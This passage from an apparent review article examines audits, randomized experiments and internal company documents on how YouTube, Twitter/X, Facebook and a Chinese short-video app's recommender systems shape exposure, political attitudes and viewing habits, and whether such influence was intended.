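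The second comparison is better evidence on whether YouTube drags ordinary people towards extremes, because it starts from videos that people really watched. Few people sit through 100 political clips of one leaning for half a minute each. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the viewer and the bots her "preference", which is a little too strong. She had recommendations switched on and may have found many of her 30 videos in the sidebar. If 3 of 30 suggestions are far-right, a bot choosing at random will take one of them a tenth of the time, while a viewer who likes such videos can pick them out every time. Nobody in the experiment used YouTube without recommendations, so it can't show what she would have watched without them.

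The viewing records end in 2022, and both audits came after YouTube's 2019 changes to how it recommends extreme videos. Neither audit is evidence of what the feed recommends in late 2026. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a 2026 review of AI and radicalisation, still calls the role of YouTube's algorithm contested.

### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one, which gave it a comparison group that outside researchers could not create. The group contained nearly two million daily active accounts when Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, studied it. They compared it with a sample of users who had the ranked feed, using tweets that legislators in seven countries posted between April and mid-August 2020.

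Every major party reached more people through the ranked feed, but in six of the seven countries the main party on the right gained more than the main party on the left. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the UK, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Being in government does not explain this, since the Conservatives were governing in the UK but in opposition in Canada.

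However, an individual politician's amplification was not significantly associated with their party. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two parties have two politicians each, and the table shows how many people out of 100 see their tweets.

| | Each politician, chronological feed | Each politician, ranked feed | Whole party, chronological feed | Whole party, ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
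| Party A | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Party B | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Every politician has doubled their audience, so each politician's individual amplification is 100%. But the ranked feed shows Party A's two politicians to different people and Party B's two to the same 20 people, so Party A's amplification is 100% and Party B's is zero. The finding about the right concerns how many different people a party reached. It does not show that Twitter gave each right-wing politician a boost.

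Huszár and colleagues found that ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country, which does not support the common belief that ranking favours the extremes. Ranking did amplify partisan American news outlets more than centrist ones, but the details depended on which service's ratings were used to classify outlets as partisan.

The ranked feed also affected the control group, whose members saw what ranked-feed users retweeted, so the measured differences were probably too small. The researchers could not say why the right gained more. They suggested that parties may use Twitter differently, and a ranking that responded to those differences could favour one side without anyone at Twitter choosing that.

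### Political tweets that users did not want

Outsiders can get a similar comparison by collecting two feeds from the same person. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for each user, while hiding them from the user. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

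The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied in the chronological feed. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| What users reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author sounds angry, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author sounds angry, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
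| Hostility towards an opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the question of influence, because if people had asked for angry political tweets, the ranking would only have been serving them well. People liked the ranking's choices slightly better overall than a chronological list, but liked its political choices less. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what they said they wanted. However, people may give survey answers that sound respectable rather than their real preferences.

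The researchers also built a feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility toward the reader's own side but left hostility toward the other side about the same. A pool of twenty tweets may have held no civil posts from opponents that the reader would welcome, but a platform with millions of posts might find some.

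Scoring tweets one at a time may also miss some of what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged a feed as a whole, by the diversity and balance of its views. A person could individually reject most tweets that oppose their views and still dislike a feed that contained none.

Even the paired design can't fully separate people's choices from the algorithm's influence. People tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so earlier recommendations had already shaped the chronological feed used for comparison.

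### Values and replies on X

The most detailed recent audit of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), examines why a ranking that learns from people's behaviour would choose posts they don't care for. The 715 American participants, recruited in September and October 2024, answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected their ranked and chronological feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

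The researchers then ranked the 19 values by how important they were to each user, and again by how much the feed's ranking amplified them. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose there were only four values, and a user ranked them as caring, loyalty, tradition and achievement. If the feed moved caring to last place and kept the others in order, the correlation would be −0.2.

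The posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. X's ranking tended to promote the posts among these that matched less well, with a correlation of −0.150 between users' values and the amplified values. It promoted posts about security, tradition and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

To find out why, the researchers looked at what people did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds.

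| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but their replies had almost no relation to their values, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post she dislikes, the model learns that she replies to such posts, the heavy weight on replies moves more of them up her feed, and she argues with those too.

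The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The engagement data include 961 events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, the reply figures are based on about 65 replies from both parties combined. The correlations for replies are also all close to zero. The researchers say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

The partisan gap has another possible explanation. Across X as a whole, the posts that attracted the most engagement fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranking that favoured generally popular posts could therefore suit Democrats less well, regardless of which posts they replied to. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said a larger supply of right-wing content was one possibility but declined to speculate much further.

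The result for Democrats is firmer than the one for Republicans. When the team repeated the study, the correlation between users' values and the amplified values was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). Users in both parties thought the ranking agreed with their values more than it did.

### Whether anyone intended the reply loop

If the loop exists, it is a good candidate for emergent influence. Somebody at Twitter gave replies a high weight, perhaps because replies look like conversation. The loop could arise without that person wanting angry users or the model representing anger, because the model only had to predict correctly which posts a user would reply to.

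Teenagers and young people describe something similar in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, a 2026 interview study. They said that when they watched or commented on posts out of worry, disagreement or a wish to help someone, the platforms sent them more posts like those. Their accounts are not measurements, but they show how easily a system that counts reactions can treat alarm as interest.

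The loop, as Epstein and colleagues describe it, would be a side effect, because a model that considers only the next post would produce it as long as the user keeps replying. A learned strategy would also make people more argumentative so that they reply more later. One day of engagement data can't show whether that is happening.

After the study appeared, Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that staff had known angry replies led the feed to show people more of it. He said that the month before, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He published no data, so his statement is the only evidence for the size of the reduction.

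If Bier is right, the people who ran the feed knew about the effect by the time they changed it. An effect that engineers neither want nor know about is plainly unintended, but one they know about and leave in place is harder to classify. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it would still be an unintended side effect if the engineers cared only about the replies, but it could be obliquely intended in Ashton's sense if they were almost certain it would continue. Bier did not say when staff found out, and a study of feeds from 2024 can't be used to date it.

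### Ranking by the values people choose

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and her colleagues tested an alternative to ranking feeds by engagement. Users set a weight for each basic value, a language model labels how strongly each post expresses those values, and the system reorders the feed accordingly.

In a hypothetical example, a viewer gives caring a weight of 3 and achievement a weight of 1. A post about a neighbour's kindness gets 2 points for caring and scores 6 (2 × 3), while a post about a promotion gets 4 points for achievement and scores 4 (4 × 1). The post about kindness therefore ranks higher, regardless of what she has clicked on before.

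In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the order that users produced with their own weights had no correlation with the order in their engagement-based feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current rankings do not reflect the values people want to see. The result does show that engagement can't be used as a measure of those values, but comparing two orderings can't show whether people would be happier with the new one after six months.

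Reordering also strengthened every value on average, because posts that express some value move above posts that express none. As a result, a user might get a feed that is kinder but also preachier.

The engagement-based feeds in this study expressed individualistic values most strongly. In the study of replies, the ranking most amplified tradition, security and conformity, which the same theory of values counts as collectivist. Both results can be true because the first describes what was in the feed and the second describes what the ranking added to the posts already available. This difference is a reason not to sum up a feed's politics or morals with one number.

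Reordering feeds by value could also isolate people from one another. Epstein said in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that a browser extension that does this is no cure-all and might just echo people's tastes. Milli and colleagues had seen a similar effect when following users' stated preferences removed the other side's tweets. Epstein's co-author Michael Bernstein would prefer a balance between confrontation and flattery, but someone would have to decide where that balance lies, and the feed would then influence people by design.

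### Exposure is not the same as influence

These audits all measure what appears on a screen. A tweet that appears for half a second counts towards a party's amplification even if the user paid no attention to it. Audits that use bots also cannot measure whether a recommender changes people's opinions, because bots have no opinions to change.

Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect, because they asked people how each tweet made them feel about the other side. But they measured only how people felt right after reading, in a survey that kept asking about politics. They were unsure whether the feeling lasts, since experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram had found no significant change in affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other.

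## Experiments that change what real users see

If a viewer's feed fills with quarrels and she comes to dislike the other political party, the quarrels may have changed her feelings, or her feelings may have changed first and led her to click on quarrels. Researchers can't tell which came first from an audit, but they can from an experiment, because they decide who gets which feed.

### Random assignment and intention-to-treat effects

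In the simplest experiment, researchers toss a coin to assign each participant either a ranked feed or a chronological one. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in age, politics, temperament and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The feed is then the only systematic difference between them.

People don't always stay on the feed they are assigned. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a chronological feed and 200 of them switch back. Leaving out those 200 would bias the comparison, because they may be the people who most enjoy the ranked feed. Researchers therefore usually measure the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to one feed and everyone assigned to the other, whatever people did afterward.

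If the chronological feed moves 800 people by 5 points and leaves the other 200 unchanged, the intention-to-treat effect is 4 points. Dividing 4 by the share who complied, 0.8, gives the 5-point effect on people who used the feed. This works only if the assignment affects people through the feed alone.

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Researchers also give a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, they have not detected an effect, but a small one may still exist.

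### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of giving randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one from late September to late December. The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform, all of whom had consented.

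People with the new feed saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. They also spent much less time on the platforms. But Guess and colleagues detected no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

A companion experiment on Facebook removed reshared posts. According to a press summary from Scimex, this cut the share of political content by nearly 20% and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants' political attitudes did not change significantly, but they knew less about the news, so the experiments could detect some effects on people's minds.

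The null result does not rule out a small effect. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* put the effect on affective polarization at under 0.03 standard deviations in three of Meta's experiments, after about a month and a half of altered feeds. National affective polarization had grown by 1.1 standard deviations over a much longer period. If every six weeks added 0.03 and none of it wore off, the total would reach 1.1 in under five years. Nobody has shown that effects add up in this way, and the true effect may be zero. Integrity Institute concluded that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to polarization, although the organization saw other reasons to doubt that social media had done so.

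In a 2024 letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to reduce untrustworthy news. The comparison group had therefore used an emergency version of the ranked feed for part of the study. Guess and colleagues replied in *Science* and stood by their findings.

The random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feeds that people had in those months, but it is weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary ranking. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, comparing it with a chronological feed could have missed harm that the usual ranking causes. Nobody ran the same experiment with the usual ranking at the same time, so it is unknown how much this matters for people's attitudes.

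### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Participants in Meta's experiment had all been using a ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could only study what happens when it is taken away. On X in 2023, users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". About a quarter of the participants in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) had already chosen the chronological feed, so the researchers could also study what happens when someone starts using the algorithm.

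They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation, and paid them to use a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks between July and September. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. Among those whose settings the researchers could check with a browser extension, 89% had kept to it.

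The table shows percentages for all four groups. The priorities row shows the average share of people's top policy concerns that Republicans also consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
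| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but none between the last two are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which reduces the risk of picking out a few lucky results. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, a change that chance could easily produce.

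Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization. Someone could come to think that the investigations into Trump were unfair without feeling colder towards Democrats. The researchers suggest that party identity and feelings about the parties are too stable to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions on current events change more easily.

The main result depends on the 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed, since only they could switch the algorithm on. Democrats' views barely changed, and the result seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

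The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. The ranking favoured conservative posts for users of both parties. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the ranked feed, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

### Why switching off may not undo switching on

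Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation may lie in the accounts people follow. Suppose the viewer has a chronological feed with 100 posts a day. She tries the ranked feed, which shows her three activists she has never heard of, and she follows them. Each posts 20 times a day. When she goes back to the chronological feed, she still follows them, so it now has 160 posts a day, 60 of them from the activists.

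Someone who has used the ranked feed for years would have followed such accounts long before the experiment. Turning the algorithm off would stop new suggestions, but this person would still follow those accounts, so their opinions might not change.

Some of the evidence supports this. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Their chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts, also had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had kept the chronological setting throughout. After seven weeks with the algorithm, they answered the three political questions in the table similarly to people who had been using it all along.

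But the explanation is based on a small sample. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 people who began on the chronological feed. The increase in the share following a conservative account, from 8.0% to 11.7%, amounts to about ten people. The estimate from the feed comparison is also imprecise, at 9.0 percentage points with an interval of 2.6 to 15.5.

The two kinds of user may also have differed from the start. The ranked feed is X's default, so people on the chronological feed had changed a setting. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for a random half of the chronological-feed users and later switch it off for some of that half.

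If the explanation is right, the Meta experiment measured only what happens when people who have used a ranked feed for years lose it for three months, which is narrower than many people assumed. It could not measure how those years had already affected them, because the accounts they had come to follow stayed in their feeds.

Newly followed accounts do not explain the whole Meta result, however. Affective polarization did not change on X even when the algorithm was switched on, so they are not needed to explain why it did not change on Facebook. The platforms also differ, since unusually many people went to X for politics. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with people new to Facebook's ranking.

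Experiments in which people stop using a platform are a useful comparison because they remove the accounts people follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

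### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers outside YouTube cannot change its recommendations for real users. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and real recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total.

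In the first three experiments, each person watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four suggestions, up to a total of five videos. The balanced version offered two suggestions from each side of the issue, while the slanted version offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. People who already held strong views started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with a random one. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by giving people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

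The slanted version changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The effect sizes given here come from an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), and some may have changed before publication. Conservatives shown slanted suggestions chose liberal videos 13 percentage points less often, about the drop expected if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Liberals shown slanted suggestions chose liberal videos 5 points more often. On a scale of policy attitudes from 0 to 1, most changes were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in the third study, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

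Many older persuasion experiments forced everyone to watch the same thing, but people who are free to choose may avoid the videos that would have persuaded them. The design avoids this problem. The opening video did have some effect on moderates, who had to watch it.

The main weakness is the short exposure. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The suggestions also depended only on the video they had just watched, not on a personal history built up over years. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of longer exposure, or effects on a small number of vulnerable people. If one viewer in a thousand became an extremist, an experiment of this size would include about nine of them, too few to noticeably change the average.

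These results are good evidence that one evening of one-sided videos does not radicalise most people, but much weaker evidence about the effect of watching such videos every night for a year.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political ones. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content: posts that express hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democratic rules.

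The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X during the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign and whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. The ten-day study was completed by 1,256 people. A browser extension intercepted each person's ranked feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight features, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and about one post in ten met that threshold.

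After three days without changes, the extension began to rearrange the feeds. In one experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. Control groups in both experiments saw unchanged feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer survey the day after the study ended.

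| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, during use | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger during use (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness during use (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All of these effects on feelings are statistically significant, though some only barely. The interval for the rise of 2.11 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, but the effect on feelings about the other party remained. The results did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

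Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.11 degrees with about three years of growth in partisan hostility in the United States. This comparison indicates the effect's size, but it doesn't mean that a week of gentler posts undid three years of growing hostility. Nobody surveyed the participants again a month later, so we don't know whether the effect lasted that long. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned that a heated election and feeds full of politics probably made people more sensitive than usual.

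74% of participants did not notice any effect of the extension on their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This helps because people who don't know what an experiment is testing are less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want.

Companies would also want to know whether a gentler feed reduces engagement. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But in the version *Science* published in 2025, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. If so, a ranking trained on engagement would tend to keep hostile posts near the top, even if nobody at the company wanted them there.

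### A reminder to sleep that kept people awake

Unlike the political experiments, which measured people's thoughts and feelings, a large experiment on a Chinese short-video app measured users' behavior and how the recommender changed in response.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night viewing on an app with more than 400 million daily users. The app asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos, each under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app gave these videos a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The researchers analysed 100,000 of those users and 100,000 from the control group.

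The change to the ranking was tiny. For the chosen users, the system added a fixed bonus:

score = usual score + bonus

The bonus applied only to reminder videos and stopped once one had appeared in the person's feed. The app showed the average user about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one of them.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the bonus, and overall use rose by 2.18%. At the app's average of 1.8 hours a day, the overall increase would be a little over two minutes a day. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include people who never saw a reminder. About 18.5% of the group saw one, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Assuming that the bonus affected only people who saw a reminder because of it, Luo and colleagues calculate that late-night use among those people rose by 93%.

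After the campaign ended, overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. As a check, the researchers looked at people the bonus could not reach because they never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and found no change in their use.

### How a campaign can retrain a recommender

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what the recommender learned from the campaign. Suppose it predicts that the viewer has little interest in celebrities. It rarely shows her any, so it collects little data that could correct the prediction. Then the campaign puts an actor's video in her feed. She watches the whole video and perhaps looks at more of his. After the next retraining, the system raises its estimate of her interest and keeps recommending similar videos, even though the bonus has ended. The campaign has changed the system's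 training data, which is a case of auto-induced distributional shift. The company's staff set off this shift without planning its result.

The researchers could not observe this retraining, so they inferred it from changes in the feeds. Games, anime and sports took up a larger share of recommendations both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while news, cars and books took up less. The categories that gained most tended to be the ones that fans of celebrity videos were getting before the campaign.

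Another possible explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrities. Luo and colleagues tested this by separating what the app recommended from the share of those recommendations that people watched. Advertising should have raised that share mainly for celebrity videos and related categories. The share rose in almost every category, with no significant link to celebrities. People spent no more time watching live streams, which a different part of the app handles, so they had not simply come to like the whole app more. The researchers admit that these tests do not completely rule out an advertising effect.

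The changes in the feeds were also small compared with the change in behaviour. Games went from about 39 to 41 of every 1,000 recommended videos, which seems too little to explain a 15% rise in late-night use. The extra viewing may itself have partly caused the changes in the feeds. The system takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later for any reason may have been shown more late-night entertainment.

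The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had previously been shown a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but none of these groups differed significantly from the people who had been shown the most. The evidence that use rose is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

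### Discovering a preference or changing it

Luo and colleagues call what happened preference discovery, meaning that the campaign revealed tastes people already had. The alternative explanation is that the campaign gave them new tastes.

Suppose the system predicts that the viewer will watch 10% of celebrity videos, and after the campaign she watches 40%. The prediction may have been wrong, and she would have watched 40% without the campaign. Or it may have been right, and the actor's friendly message at two in the morning got her interested. The log and the recommendations that followed would look the same in both cases.

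Before the campaign, the company could show a few celebrity videos to a random sample of similar users to measure how much they already liked such videos. It could also retrain the system for only half of the people who saw a reminder and keep the old version for the rest. If only the half with the retrained system kept staying up late, the new recommendations would be the cause. If both halves did, the campaign had probably changed the people themselves, for example by starting a habit.

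The existing evidence fits both explanations. People watched a larger share of what the app recommended, which could mean that the recommendations suited them better or that people are less choosy late at night. The effect on late-night use also shrank from about 14% in the first week to under 4% in the last. An existing taste should not fade that quickly once the system has found it, but a new habit might. Later retraining could also have weakened the effect.

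Discovery isn't necessarily harmless either. The viewer may really like celebrity videos but also want to be asleep by midnight. The app records every video she finishes, but not the nights when she wished she had stopped. In Ashton and Franklin's terms, the system can be right about her preferences and still work against her meta-preferences.

On X, too, a person who follows a conservative activist after switching the algorithm on may have found someone they already agreed with. The survey answers are better evidence of change, because opinions on the investigations into Trump changed, not only viewing habits. But the effect was concentrated among people who were probably receptive to conservative arguments, so the feed may have strengthened leanings they already had.

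### Comparing the five experiments

| Experiment | What the researchers or company changed | Length | Feelings about the other party | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed replaced by a chronological one | Three months | No significant change | Less time on the platforms, no significant change in political attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched on or off | Seven weeks | No significant change | More conservative views on policy and current events when switched on |
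| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided suggestions | One session | No substantial change | Different videos watched |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | One week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder | Less or more anger and sadness during use |
| Luo and colleagues | Higher scores for sleep reminders | Eight days, plus eight weeks of follow-up | Not measured | More late-night use |

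The kind of change researchers make to a feed seems to matter more than how long it lasts. One week with fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party, but three months with a chronological feed did not. A chronological feed alters the amount of politics, entertainment, news and hostility at once, while Piccardi and colleagues picked out the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents.

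An experiment's result also depends on which outcomes it measures. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about party loyalty and feelings towards the parties, they would have reported that the algorithm had no political effect. Its effect appeared only in the questions about policy and current events. Those questions can date quickly, since opinions about an investigation or a war may depend on what happened that month.

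The experiments also studied different groups of people. Participants in the four political experiments were Americans who knew they were taking part in research, and most of the X users were interested enough in politics to have a lot of it in their feeds. The app's users were in China and followed their usual evening routines. None of the results gives a single figure for the effect of "the algorithm" on people in general.

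### Why an effect does not show that a system pursued it

Random assignment can show that a feed changed people's opinions or bedtimes. But none of the five experiments showed that the system pursued that change, because none varied how much the change helped the system meet its objective.

Two of these experiments could not have shown unintended influence, because the researchers designed the influence themselves. Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move, and Liu and colleagues chose how one-sided the suggestions would be. Their results show how people respond to such content, but not why a company's own ranking might select it. The Meta experiment detected no change in attitudes, so it gave no evidence that a system was pursuing one.

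Gauthier and colleagues found that X's real ranking shifted opinions, but it could have done so without being designed to influence anyone's politics. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. A model that only predicts which posts people will react to would tend to choose popular ones, and if conservative activists were especially good at getting reactions, their posts would rise. Someone at X could also have deliberately favoured conservative content. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company, but the 2020 audit had already found that the ranking favoured the right under the previous owners. Comparing two feeds cannot distinguish between these explanations.

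The sleep-reminder experiment comes closest to showing unintended influence, because it increased what the app's ranking was built to increase. The app's staff had publicly aimed for the opposite, so they probably didn't intend the extra late nights, although the company also wanted to learn how its system would respond. But a system wouldn't need to plan ahead to produce these results. A recommender that optimizes only for the next video would also show more games and celebrities once it predicted from its logs that people would watch them, and the late nights would follow as a side effect.

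## Company documents, published code and legal proceedings

Audits and experiments can show what a feed contained or how it affected people, but usually not what its makers wanted. For example, a company that secretly wanted to keep people awake could have run the same sleep-reminder campaign and produced the same viewing figures.

Internal records can show what staff intended, which side effects they noticed and how they responded. If an analyst at the viewer's video app had written in alarm that quarrels had doubled, the increase was probably unplanned. The next step would be to look for any reply to the analyst.

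### Facebook's 2018 change

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. According to Metz, a CNN Business reporter who saw internal documents, the company quickly drew up a plan that December to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It launched the new ranking early in 2018.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly justified the change in January by citing research that found passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported, from leaked memos and training videos, that the company also had a less publicised aim of reversing the decline in comments and other engagement. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using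 Facebook altogether. The two aims are compatible, and one employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

Facebook measured its success with points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. The table shows the scores of two invented posts under this system.

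| Post | Likes | Reactions | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 100 | 10 | 2 | 100 + 50 + 60 = 210 |
| An attack on a politician | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 + 100 + 300 = 420 |

The attack scores twice as many points as the photo, although fewer people responded to it. Facebook also multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. If friends' responses counted three times as much, the photo would outscore the attack, with 630 points. The company could therefore sincerely expect the formula to favour friends and family. But the reported points did not distinguish between a comment that consoled someone and one that insulted them.

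Starting in 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff member's warning that this could lead to more controversial posts and, inadvertently, to more spam and abuse. Internal research the following year linked angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news. The company eventually cut the angry face's weight to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

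The 2018 change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts from close contacts were also more trustworthy. But many users told Facebook that summer that their feeds had got worse, and its data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry voices more prominence.

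That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained in an email that Facebook's new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed. Peretti had a reason to complain because BuzzFeed had lost traffic, but Facebook's data scientists cited his email in their own memo.

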